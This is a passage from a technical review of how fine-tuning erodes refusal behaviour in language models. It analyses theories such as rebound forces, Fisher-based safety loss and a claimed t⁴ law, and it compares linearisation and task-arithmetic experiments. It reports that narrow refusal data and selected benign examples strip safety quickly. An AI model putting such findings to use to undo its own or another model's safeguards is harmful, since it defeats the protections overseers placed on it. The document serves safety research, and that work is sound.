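To get from training data to a change in logits, Huang and colleagues use the gradient step from the previous section. For a one-token answer trained with cross-entropy, Δz ≈ ηK(d − π). Here π is the model's current distribution over tokens, d is the distribution in the training data, and K is the neural tangent kernel, now a matrix with a row and a column for each token's logit. Substituting this gives

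Δp ≈ ηp(1 − p)·[(q⁺ − q⁻)ᵀKd − (q⁺ − q⁻)ᵀKπ].

They call the term with d the driving force. It is positive when the training data resemble the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones, with K as the measure of resemblance. The term with π, including its minus sign, is the rebound force. If K is the identity matrix, the rebound force equals

−pΣ(qᵢ⁺)² + (1 − p)Σ(qᵢ⁻)².

Each sum of squares measures how narrow a distribution is. For refusals, it is 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it spreads them evenly over ten tokens. When p = 0.98 and unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound force is −0.978 for the model that refuses with one token and −0.096 for the model that uses ten, about a tenfold difference. This leads to the testable prediction that models trained on repetitive refusals should lose them faster than models trained on varied ones.

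The rebound force is the part of the ordinary cross-entropy gradient that pushes down whatever the model currently predicts. Its formula doesn't include the pretrained model, although the name "rebound" suggests a pull back towards it. If the training data match the model's own predictions (d = π), the two forces cancel exactly.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are easier to reverse. The factor p(1 − p) counteracts this effect because it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. If safe and unsafe answers are equally narrow, the rebound contribution to Δp is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which peaks near p = 0.79 and falls to a fifth of its peak by p = 0.98. A model that almost always refuses should therefore lose its refusals slowly at first and then faster. So a sudden collapse in the refusal rate, or a safety basin (a flat region of weight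 space with steep edges), doesn't by itself imply that the logits respond nonlinearly.

### How stable the kernel has to be

The formula for a single step uses the kernel at the current weights, so it holds whether or not the kernel changes later. Forecasting a whole run from the starting model also requires an assumption about how the kernel changes. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, had already decomposed fine-tuning into the influence of each step on other possible responses, and Huang and colleagues adopt their assumption of a "relatively stable kernel". *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) explains that, under this assumption, the relative influence of learning one example on other inputs stays roughly the same during training. The assumption is weaker than the lazy regime's constant kernel because the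 kernel's overall size may change.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports this pattern in language models. The kernel did not stay constant during fine-tuning, but its direction was remarkably stable. If only the size changes, the kernel at time t is c(t)K₀, and the outputs f follow

df/dt = −ηc(t)K₀χ,

where χ is again the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. A clock that runs c(t) times as fast removes c(t) from the equation and leaves the dynamics of a fixed kernel. The outputs follow the same path at a different speed. A forecast from the initial kernel could then be right about which answers change together and wrong about how many steps the change takes.

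Huang and colleagues argue that their setting, full fine-tuning of base models on limited data, matches the one in which Ren and Sutherland checked the assumption about the kernel. They don't measure the kernel in their own runs, and they leave open whether the assumption holds at industrial scale.

### Experiments on losing and relearning safety

Their experiments use the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, which have no chat training, after a warm-up on Alpaca. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because its base version already had some safety training.

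They trained models on safe answers to harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset, then on unsafe answers. Safety quickly fell back to its baseline, no matter how long the safe training had lasted. The same happened in reverse when they trained models on harmful advice and then on good advice. These results fit the theory but barely test it, since almost any theory predicts that training on unsafe answers makes a model less safe.

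The test of narrowness is more informative. Huang and colleagues built four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts. One repeated a single refusal sentence, one drew on ten such sentences, one used ordinary safe answers from Qwen3-8B, and one rewrote those answers in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower safety rates. When later trained on unsafe answers, they also lost safety faster than models trained on the broader sets, even from the same starting safety rate. The theory predicts this order, although the sets also differ in length and content, which could affect how quickly a model forgets them.

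The order was the same when the later training used Alpaca instead of unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues say that this isolates the rebound force, because data unrelated to safety should produce little driving force. But in the general formula, both forces act through the same K, which links the harmful prompt to the training prompt, so if Alpaca has little influence on harmful prompts, both forces are small. A simpler possibility is that training on one refusal sentence makes the model refuse some Alpaca prompts too. Alpaca training would then correct those refusals and also weaken the refusals on harmful prompts.

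In the last experiment, the models went through safe training, unsafe training and safe training again. Huang and colleagues varied the length of the first stage and stopped the second when the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its original value. Models with a longer first stage relearned safety faster in the third. The researchers call this effect rehearsal priming and also found it for sentiment and emergent misalignment.

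The models at the start of the third stage had matching safety rates but different answer distributions. In one series of Gemma runs, the average log-probability per token on the original safe answers was −1.376 before any safety training. It was −1.152 after 128 steps of safe training and its reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and reversal. The geometric-mean probability per token therefore rose from about 25% to 35%. The trend was noisier for emergent misalignment, where one seed's longest run had a lower value than its shortest. A forecast based only on the current safety rate would therefore omit part of what determines the effect of the next update.

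Huang and colleagues could not measure either force directly, because q⁺, q⁻ and K are too large to compute for these models. They describe their results as consistency evidence and never compare a predicted Δp with a measured one.

### Starting from a safety optimum

Springer and colleagues assume, more precisely, that the starting model's answer distribution already equals the ideal one. The loss of safety after an update is then

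D(Δθ) = E[log π(y | x; θ₀) − log π(y | x; θ₀ + Δθ)],

where π(y | x; θ) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, and the average runs over answers that the starting model would give. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero at Δθ = 0 and can never be negative, so its gradient there must be zero. The first surviving term is

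D(Δθ) ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, with F = E[ggᵀ],

where g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability and F is the Fisher information matrix.

Under this definition, every change in the answer distribution counts as damage. If the starting model refuses a harmful prompt 98% of the time, an update that raises the refusal rate to 99% counts as a loss of safety, because the starting rate is ideal by assumption. Refusal rates can improve in practice, as Llama's did slightly when Guo and colleagues trained it with LoRA on 100 harmless examples.

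An appendix replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the loss of safety is at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ minus a term proportional to ‖Δθ‖³. The gradient must still be zero. Otherwise, a small enough step along it would improve safety by an amount proportional to the step's length, which would violate the bound.

### The interaction between two updates

For two updates Δ₁ and Δ₂, the quadratic expands to

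½(Δ₁ + Δ₂)ᵀF(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = ½Δ₁ᵀFΔ₁ + ½Δ₂ᵀFΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀFΔ₂.

The last term is the interaction. It is positive if the updates tend to change the same answers' log-probabilities in the same direction, and negative if they tend to change them in opposite directions.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the interaction between the two updates lies between −2√(D₁D₂) and +2√(D₁D₂), where D₁ and D₂ are their separate losses. The joint loss therefore lies between (√D₁ − √D₂)² and (√D₁ + √D₂)². If each update alone causes a loss of 0.1, the two together can cause a loss of anywhere from 0 to 0.4. Adding the separate losses gives 0.2, which is right only if the interaction is zero. D₁ and D₂ alone don't determine where in its range the joint loss falls, but together with Δ₁ᵀFΔ₂ they do.

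An update can still matter when it is much less damaging than the other. If the separate losses are 0.01 and 1, the joint loss can be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.21, so adding the less damaging update could change the loss by about 20% in either direction.

### Random updates and curved paths

Springer and colleagues next consider updates in random directions. For a random update of length s in n dimensions, the expected loss is s²·Tr(F)/(2n), where Tr(F) is the sum of F's eigenvalues, because a random direction has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along each axis. If 100 directions out of a billion carried nearly all the curvature, a random update would have only about a ten-millionth of its squared length in them, so random fine-tuning would be almost harmless.

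Ordinary fine-tuning often damages refusals, so its updates can't be random in this sense. The obvious explanation is that the training gradient overlaps the sensitive directions from the start, which gives a loss proportional to t² after training time t. Springer and colleagues focus on a less obvious case, in which the initial gradient avoids those directions but the training path later curves towards them.

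Under idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the update after time t is

θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg₀ + ½t²Hg₀ + O(t³),

where g₀ and H are the gradient and the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start. Even if g₀ has no component in a sensitive direction, Hg₀ may have one. Consider a model with a harmless weight a and a sensitive weight b, both starting at zero, with fine-tuning loss a + kab. The initial gradient is (1, 0), so training moves only a at first. As a becomes negative, the gradient for b becomes ka, and b starts to rise:

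a ≈ −t, b ≈ ½kt².

If the loss of safety is ½λb², it grows as λk²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

This bending can happen while the network stays in the linear regime. Suppose two training examples push b in opposite directions, and their effects cancel at the start. If the model learns one example faster, that example's error shrinks sooner, so its push fades first and the other's remains. The gradients of the outputs can stay constant throughout.

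A linear forecast from the first training step would miss the bend in the training path. Arithmetic on a finished update avoids this problem because Δθ already includes the effect of the whole path, and ½ΔθᵀFΔθ applies to Δθ whatever path training took.

Some indirect evidence fits this account. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to a gradient from harmful data. Fine-tuning on them still raised the attack success rate on Llama to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. But the selection used only one harmful gradient, so the initial update may still have overlapped with other sensitive directions, which could also explain the result.

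### The t⁴ law

Springer and colleagues generalise this example with three conditions. A few directions carry almost all of F's curvature, the initial gradient nearly avoids them, and the bend enters them with a strength of at least γ, where

γ ≤ ‖F^½PHg₀‖

and P projects onto the sensitive directions. Their main result says that the loss of safety then grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, where λ is a lower bound on the Fisher eigenvalues in those directions.

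This counts λ twice, because γ already contains F^½. In the two-weight example, γ = k√λ, so the true loss, λk²t⁴/8, equals γ²t⁴/8. Doubling λ doubles the true loss but quadruples λγ²t⁴. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without the extra λ. The error appears to come from combining a result that uses plain distance, and so needs a factor of λ, with one that uses distance already weighted by F.

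A more serious problem is that the remainder in the proof is too large. The proof bounds the loss from below by a t⁴ term minus an error of order t³. For small t the error is larger than the t⁴ term (at t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴), so the law doesn't follow. Changing the loss of safety in the two-weight model from ½λb² to ½λ(b − ½ka²)² gives a counterexample. F and γ are unchanged at the start, because a² has zero gradient at a = 0. But training now moves the weights along the curve b ≈ ½ka², where the loss is almost zero, so the loss grows only as t⁸.

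Another appendix lets the sensitive directions rotate during training but requires the rotation to be small compared with γ, which would exclude this example. That appendix still keeps the t³ error. The t⁴ law is best read as describing one way that damage can grow, with an exponent that depends on how the safety measure curves.

Even where the mechanism applies, its t⁴ term may not dominate the loss at first. Any initial overlap with the sensitive directions adds a t² term, which is larger than the t⁴ term when t is small enough.

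No experiment in the paper or its appendices measures t⁴ growth. Springer and colleagues compare models after fine-tuning and don't track the loss of safety during training. They also don't estimate γ, because they consider the necessary second-order calculation too computationally demanding. They cite the rapid collapse of refusals in earlier work as support, but rapid collapse isn't enough to determine the exponent, and the factor p(1 − p) can also produce a slow start followed by a steep fall.

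A direct test would be to plot the log of the KL divergence against the log of training time and check whether the slope is near 4 rather than 2. Time should be measured as the accumulated learning rate rather than the number of steps, because many runs raise the learning rate linearly from zero at the start. During that warmup, the accumulated rate grows as the square of the step count, so ordinary t² damage would appear to grow as the fourth power of the step count.

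### Fisher spectra and the overlap score

What Springer and colleagues did test is whether a few directions dominate F, and whether finished updates that overlap those directions do more harm.

To estimate the spectra, they computed gradients on 100 safe BeaverTails answers, treated each weight matrix separately, and used random projection to reduce its gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell off sharply in every type of matrix. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a Fisher matrix estimated from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the rank of the true matrix.

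Guo and colleagues computed the same kind of matrix for refusals and for SciQ, a set of science questions that serves as a control, using 100 inputs each. The largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27.1% for SciQ, so refusals look more concentrated than this other skill. But refusals also tend to use similar wording, which would make their gradients similar, so the concentration may come partly from repetitive text as well as from safety.

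They also found that F changes during training. Safety training lowered its largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the largest eigenvalue in one of the last layer's matrices by a factor of 11.2 for refusals, but only 1.2 for SciQ. If the curvature grows that much during training, a forecast based on the starting F would underestimate the damage.

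Both groups estimate F from fixed target answers, whereas the true Fisher matrix averages over answers sampled from the model. The gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability, and F contains the square of this gradient. A fall in a refusal token's probability from 0.99 to 0.90 would therefore raise F about a hundredfold, even if the gradients of the logits stayed the same. So the changes that Guo and colleagues measured may partly reflect how well the model predicts the target refusals, especially since they took their safety inputs from the safety-training set.

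Springer and colleagues compute an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, for each weight matrix, where ΔW is the weight change flattened into a vector and compressed in the same way as the gradients. This is the quadratic loss from above without the factor of ½. They fine-tuned two models on seven datasets and had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate the harmfulness of answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Full, Qwen3-1.7B | Full, Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA, Llama-3.2-3B |
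|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School maths | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected to do damage | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Financial advice (risky) | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Medical advice (bad) | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

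Under full fine-tuning, the overlap was much higher for the two bad-advice datasets and the explicitly harmful one than for the benign datasets. However, the overlap did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the benign ones, although the selected examples did about as much harm as bad advice. A forecast would be most useful here because these examples look harmless. School maths in Qwen also fits this pattern poorly, since it produced a harmfulness score of 3.42, yet Springer and colleagues describe the overlap of benign datasets as substantially lower than that of the harmful ones.

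For LoRA, the overlap score didn't clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions in the weights, or that its paths bend more strongly. The second explanation seems inconsistent with the formula, because the score uses the finished update, which already includes the effect of any bend. Other possible causes are updates too large for the quadratic approximation, interactions between weight matrices that the score leaves out, or noise from the compression. With 4,096 random dimensions, the noise in an inner product is about 1/64 of the product of the two vectors' lengths, which could hide a small overlap.

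The score's formula contains ΔW, so someone has to fine-tune the model before computing it. The score could replace the safety evaluation after fine-tuning, but not the training run. Springer and colleagues nevertheless present it as a way to assess risk from just the dataset and a precomputed F.

### Where the first-order term goes

Ignoring compression, the overlap score is the average of (g·ΔW)² over the safe answers, where g·ΔW is the first-order prediction of the change in one answer's log-probability. Squaring removes the sign, so an update predicted to lower every safe answer's log-probability gets the same score as one predicted to raise each of them by the same amount.

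A prompt with one refusal token and one compliance token illustrates the difference between the two theories. Suppose the model refuses with probability p = 0.98, and an update changes the refusal margin by a small amount Δm. The refusal probability then changes by about p(1 − p)Δm, and the KL divergence from the starting model is about ½p(1 − p)(Δm)². Both approximations are close to the exact values.

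| Change in refusal margin | Change in refusal probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.0021 | 0.00010 |
| −0.2 | −0.0043 | 0.00042 |
| +0.1 | +0.0019 | 0.00009 |

Doubling the margin change roughly doubles the effect on the probability and quadruples the divergence. If the −0.2 change comes from two updates of −0.1 each, their effects on the probability nearly add, but about half of their joint divergence comes from the interaction between them. Strengthening the refusal produces about as much divergence as weakening it by the same amount.

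Using log-probabilities doesn't by itself remove the first-order term. If the ideal model always refuses this prompt, the expected log-probability of an ideal answer is log p, which changes by about (1 − p)Δm, or −0.002 for a margin change of −0.1. The term vanishes in Springer and colleagues' analysis only because they assume that the starting model is already ideal. In Huang and colleagues' formula, the term also shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, but it never reaches zero because a softmax with finite logits keeps p below 1.

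One could check which description suits a given chat model using the gradients already needed for the overlap score. The average of g·Δθ over a set of refusals gives the first-order change in their log-probability, and half the average of its square gives the Fisher estimate. If the starting model were ideal and the refusals were typical samples of its answers, the first average would be close to zero.

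For the prompt above, the second-order part of the change in log p is half as large as the first-order part once the margin has moved by about 1. But the margin has to fall by almost 4 before compliance becomes as likely as refusal. Neither expansion is accurate for p over that distance, even if the margin responds linearly throughout.

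## Measurements: does real fine-tuning stay in the linear regime?

The direct test takes the update that training produced, applies it to the first-order expansion of the starting model, and compares the result with the real fine-tuned model. Malladi and colleagues ran this test on a small text model. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) ran it on CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it to text descriptions of the possible classes. They call the test post-hoc linearisation in their paper, *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. Their results show that arithmetic on updates can work even when fine-tuning is not linear.

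### Linearising a finished update

The linearised model's output is the starting model's output plus the first-order prediction, ∇f·Δθ. The linearised and fine-tuned models use the same Δθ, so any difference between their outputs comes from the higher-order terms that the expansion drops. Standard software can compute ∇f·Δθ alongside the ordinary output without storing the gradient of every output, and a linearised model takes about two to three times as long to run as the original.

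Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of CLIP's image encoder (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) separately on eight tasks, including classifying car models, traffic signs, satellite photos and handwritten digits. For all three, the linearised models were much less accurate on single tasks than the actual fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning had left the linear regime.

A large accuracy gap between the two models in this comparison rules out linearity, because their outputs must differ. Equal accuracies don't confirm linearity, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest and the outputs can still differ.

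They then added all eight updates to the starting weights and measured the average accuracy on the eight tasks. They also subtracted one update at a time to make the model forget that update's task as much as possible while keeping at least 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark. They chose the scale of the updates, between 0 and 1, separately for each method.

| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
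|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Addition, real network | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Addition, same updates in the linearised network | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Addition, updates trained in the linearised network | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |
| Subtraction, real network (lower is better) | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Subtraction, same updates in the linearised network | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
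| Subtraction, updates trained in the linearised network | 10.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

In ViT-B/32, adding the updates raised accuracy by 23.0 points in the real network but only 8.7 in the linearised one, so most of the gain depended on the higher-order terms. This contradicts earlier researchers' suggestion that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning is linear. It also means that successful addition is not evidence that the first-order prediction holds.

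Subtracting an update worked better in the linearised network, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute to weaker interference between tasks. Curvature may also contribute directly. To second order, subtracting an update Δθ changes the output by −∇f·Δθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, where H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. The second term has the same sign whether one adds or subtracts the update, so subtraction in a real network doesn't exactly mirror addition.

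Normalised accuracy gives a rough estimate of how far the fine-tuning was from linear. It is the combined model's accuracy on each task divided by that of a model fine-tuned on that task alone, averaged across tasks. For ViT-B/32, it was 76.5% in the real network and 81.9% in the linearised one. Dividing the combined models' average accuracies by these figures suggests single-task accuracies of about 93% and 70%, so the linearised model recovered a little under half of the improvement from fine-tuning. For ViT-L/14, the same calculation gives about 60%.

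These figures are close to the 50% that Malladi and colleagues required to count a task as linear. The two groups reached opposite-sounding conclusions partly because they set different standards. A prediction that misses 40% of the change would usually be too inaccurate to forecast refusals, whether or not the fine-tuning is called linear.

Larger models may be closer to linear. The gap between real and linearised addition fell from 14.3 points in ViT-B/32 to 9.9 in ViT-L/14, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that each weight has to change less when a model has more weights. But most of the fall came between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which have about the same number of weights and differ mainly in how finely they divide the image. Three image models are too few to extrapolate to a chat model with billions of weights.

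### Weight disentanglement

If linearity doesn't explain task arithmetic, something else has to. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose weight disentanglement. Suppose that update Δθₜ comes from a task whose inputs form a set Dₜ, and that the sets for different tasks don't overlap. The model is disentangled if, for a given range of scales αₜ,

f(x; θ₀ + Σₛ αₛΔθₛ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜΔθₜ) when x is in Dₜ,

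and the output equals f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets. On a photo of a car, a model with all eight updates then behaves as if it had only the car update. The car update's own effect on that photo can still be nonlinear.

Task arithmetic requires disentanglement between tasks as well as additive effects. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a linearised ViT-B/32 from random weights on each of eight tasks. In a linearised network, the effects of updates on the outputs add exactly. Average single-task accuracy was 27.8%, but adding all eight updates together gave only 3.8%, below the untrained network's 5.3%, because each update also changed the outputs on the other tasks' images. Accuracy in the ordinary (non-linearised) network, also fine-tuned from random weights, fell from 48.5% to 5.5%. Pretraining must therefore supply the separation between tasks.

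CLIP's neural tangent kernel showed some separation between tasks. The kernel components that a linearised model uses to learn satellite photos were much stronger on satellite photos than on cars. If the components vanished completely on the other task, that would be sufficient for disentanglement in a linearised network, but they vanished only partly.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that disentanglement describes the desired outcome without identifying its cause. That seems right, since the definition is equivalent to saying that task arithmetic works without interference. The definition is still useful because one can measure how badly disentanglement fails.

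Updates can have additive effects on refusals without being disentangled. For example, if fine-tuning on maths lowers the refusal margin on a harmful prompt by 1, fine-tuning on summaries lowers it by 2, and both together lower it by 3, the effects add. But the updates are not disentangled, because neither should have affected that prompt at all. Disentanglement failed in the earlier experiments on harmless data, where maths problems and Alpaca weakened refusals.

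The definition doesn't apply to a safety vector combined with an update trained on harmful answers, because both concern harmful prompts and so have overlapping input sets. In that case, the relevant quantity is the interaction term.

### Why interference grows with scale

To measure interference between two updates, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define the disentanglement error

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E[dist(f(x; θ₀ + αₜΔθₜ), f(x; θ₀ + α₁Δθ₁ + α₂Δθ₂))],

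where the sum runs over the two tasks and the average for each task is over its own inputs. The distance is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. The error is therefore the share of task 1's images on which adding the second update changes the prediction, plus the same share for task 2. It ranges from 0 to 2.

They computed it for scales from −3 to 3. In CLIP, the error was small in a region around the starting weights and rose when both scales exceeded 1. A second-order expansion shows why. On an image from task 1, adding the second update to the first changes the output by about

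α₂∇f·Δθ₂ + ½α₂²Δθ₂ᵀHΔθ₂ + α₁α₂Δθ₁ᵀHΔθ₂.

The first term is interference that would occur even in a linear network, and the last is the interaction between the updates. If both scales double, the first term doubles and the other two quadruple.

Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 1 + 3α₁ − 0.5α₂ − 2α₁α₂, and both updates have the same scale α.

| Scale α | Margin with update 1 only | Margin with both | Margin with both, without the interaction |
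|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 7 | −2 | 6 |

At scale 2, the interaction is larger than the first update's entire benefit, and the prediction becomes wrong. In a linear network, the benefit and the interference would grow at the same rate, so the margin between them would keep rising.

The table also shows a weakness of the disentanglement error. At scale 1, the second update reduces the margin from 4 to 1.5 but doesn't change the predicted class, so the error for this image is zero. A low disentanglement error can therefore hide large interactions in the logits, just as a refusal rate can.

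Combining more updates makes the problem worse, because eight updates have 28 pairwise interactions while two have one. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) repeated the eight-task experiment in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* and also reported results at scale 1, where the updates are added at full size. Adding eight ordinary updates to ViT-B/32 gave 73.5% accuracy at the best scale but 32.0% at scale 1, below the starting model's 48.4%. Updates trained and combined in the linearised network gave 78.8% at the best scale and 76.7% at scale 1.

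Updates can therefore look much more compatible at the best scale than they are at full strength (scale 1). Results at scale 1 are the relevant ones for anyone who adds finished updates without rescaling them.

### Training updates not to interfere

Porrello and colleagues try to prevent interference during fine-tuning. In a linearised network, adding an update Δθ₂ at scale α changes the outputs on an input from task 1 by αJΔθ₂, where J is the matrix of output gradients. The average squared change over task 1's inputs is

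α²Δθ₂ᵀG₁Δθ₂, with G₁ = E[JᵀJ].

They add this quantity to the training loss for task 2. It has the same form as Springer and colleagues' overlap score, but uses gradients of the raw outputs instead of gradients of an answer's log-probability. Once G₁ is computed, training on task 2 no longer requires task 1's data.

The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to store. Porrello and colleagues treat each layer separately and approximate its part of the matrix as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from gradients at its outputs. About 128 to 256 examples per task were enough, and the matrices for all eight tasks took four minutes to compute.

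With this penalty, adding the eight updates in a linearised ViT-B/32 gave 85.8% accuracy at scale 1 and 86.0% at the best scale. Models fine-tuned separately for each task averaged 90.9%. The penalty also helped in a non-linearised network with only the attention layers fine-tuned, raising accuracy from 22.5% to 60.3% at scale 1 and from 78.2% to 83.1% at the best scale. So a penalty derived from the first-order expansion can reduce interference in a network that doesn't follow the expansion, but accuracy still depends heavily on scale.

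Porrello and colleagues also tested a language model, T5-base, on six datasets that mostly ask whether one sentence follows from another. At the best scale, adding the updates gave 75.7% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, 76.9% with linearised fine-tuning and 78.7% with linearised fine-tuning plus the penalty. A related method that used the other tasks' data reached 81.3%, and separate models averaged 85.9%. The penalty helped less than it did in the small image model, and they suggest that text may need a more accurate approximation of the matrix.

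The only language model that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested was also T5-base. They measured its disentanglement error for film-review sentiment and question answering, and found low error in a region around the starting weights. This shows that two rather different tasks interfere little with each other in that region, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is linear.

Liu and colleagues instead add a penalty of ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖² for each weight matrix, where ΔW is the change in that matrix. The penalty pushes the columns of ΔW towards unit length and right angles to one another. They argue that this also makes the updates from different tasks nearly orthogonal, and they found lower cosine similarities between updates. They tested the same three CLIP encoders and no language models.

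The theory behind the method is weak. Its proofs rely on the first-order expansion, which failed the direct test on these encoders. Liu and colleagues cite the nearly 90° angles between the columns of CLIP's weight matrices as evidence that pretraining separates the features for different tasks, but random columns meet at similar angles. Two random vectors with 768 entries, for example, are typically within about 2° of a right angle, yet task arithmetic doesn't work on networks with random weights.

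The method still improves addition. In ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 73.4%, and in ViT-L/14 from 84.1% to 88.2%. Normalised accuracy rose much more, from 77.6% to 93.9% in ViT-B/32 and from 89.2% to 100.1% in ViT-L/14. Liu and colleagues interpret the 100.1% figure as a sign that there was almost no interference.

However, normalised accuracy also rises when the single-task models get worse. Dividing the averages as before suggests that the penalty lowered single-task accuracy from about 91% to 78% in ViT-B/32 and from about 94% to 88% in ViT-L/14. Much of the apparent fall in interference therefore comes from comparing against weaker single-task models. A safety method could have the same problem, because an update that barely teaches the model its task will also have little effect on refusals.

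### Straight paths under reinforcement learning

The evidence on larger language models concerns a different kind of linearity, the straightness of the path the weights take during training. Wang and colleagues found nearly straight paths under reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They describe 13 settings, which their detailed results list as 12 reinforcement-learning runs and one supervised run. The 12 reinforcement-learning runs cover models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, three learning algorithms, and tasks in maths, code and instruction following.

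Across the twelve runs, Wang and colleagues found median R² values of 0.73 to 0.87 for the weights and 0.73 to 0.84 for the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of maths solutions. The supervised run had medians of 0.43 for the weights and 0.34 for the token log-probabilities.

The supervised fine-tuning run differed from the reinforcement learning runs in model, dataset and learning rate, and any of these differences could have made its path less straight. Its learning rate was 10⁻³, at least a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ used for reinforcement learning with the same optimiser. It was also a single run, which isn't enough to establish how supervised fine-tuning behaves in general.

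Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training penalises good steps in failed solutions and rewards bad steps in successful ones. Over many training updates these errors mostly cancel, leaving a steady drift towards patterns common in successful solutions. To test this, they added noise to supervised training by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when they added more noise. Noise can therefore straighten a path, though in this test it closed less than half of the gap in R² between supervised training and most of the reinforcement-learning runs.

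They also prove that the training gradient stays close to a fixed direction while the weights remain near their starting values. But the proof assumes lazy training, so it isn't evidence that these runs were in the linear regime.

An R² of 0.7 is also a low threshold for calling a path straight. If a quantity grows as t² from the start of training, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced measurements has an R² of about 0.94. The R² is about 0.84 for t³ and 0.75 for t⁴. Even the t⁴ growth in safety damage that Springer and colleagues propose would count as strongly linear by this standard.

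Extrapolation is a harder test because the line has to predict weights it wasn't fitted to. Wang and colleagues extended the line between the weights at steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on a maths competition rose until about step 900, three times the original update, and then fell. They attribute the fall to errors in the estimated direction, which grow as the line gets longer, although curvature in the network's response could have the same effect. When they alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated steps, the model needed 180 real steps to reach an accuracy that ordinary training reached after about 1,100.

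### From a straight path to a linear output

A model's output can change nonlinearly even when its weights move in a straight line, because a layer's weights and input change together and their product contains a t² term, where t is the position along the line. In the layer that Wang and colleagues examined, this term was small, and most of the change in output came from earlier layers changing the layer's input rather than from the change in its own weights.

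A high R² for the output against time doesn't show that fine-tuning stays in the linear regime either. Suppose a single weight follows the straight path w = t from t = 0, and the output is w². The output's R² against time is about 0.94, but its gradient at the starting weight is zero, so the first-order prediction is that the output never changes.

Even from an exactly linear output, we would learn about only one direction in weight space. Two runs with straight paths and linear outputs could still interfere when we add their updates, as in the earlier example of the product uv. Wang and colleagues extend single runs and don't combine separate ones, so their results apply to scaling an update, not to adding two.

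### The missing measurement on refusals

These experiments tracked image classes, labels for pairs of sentences, and performance on maths and code, but not refusals. The direct test for refusals uses the gradient of the refusal margin on each harmful prompt to make a first-order prediction of how the margin will change, then compares that prediction with the measured change.

A cheaper check for curvature needs no gradients. One can measure the margin m with the update added and with it subtracted, then compute

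½[m(θ₀ + Δθ) + m(θ₀ − Δθ)] − m(θ₀).

In the linear regime, adding and subtracting an update change the margin by equal and opposite amounts, so the average of the two resulting margins equals the starting margin. Suppose the margin starts at 4, falls to 1.5 with the update added, and rises to 5 with it subtracted. The average is 3.25, which is 0.75 below the starting margin, so 0.75 of the 2.5-point fall comes from second-order and other even terms. The remaining 1.75 includes the first-order effect and any third-order effect. Repeating the check with half the update helps separate them, because halving the update halves a first-order effect and divides a third-order effect by eight.

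## Interpolation experiments: safety along the line between two models

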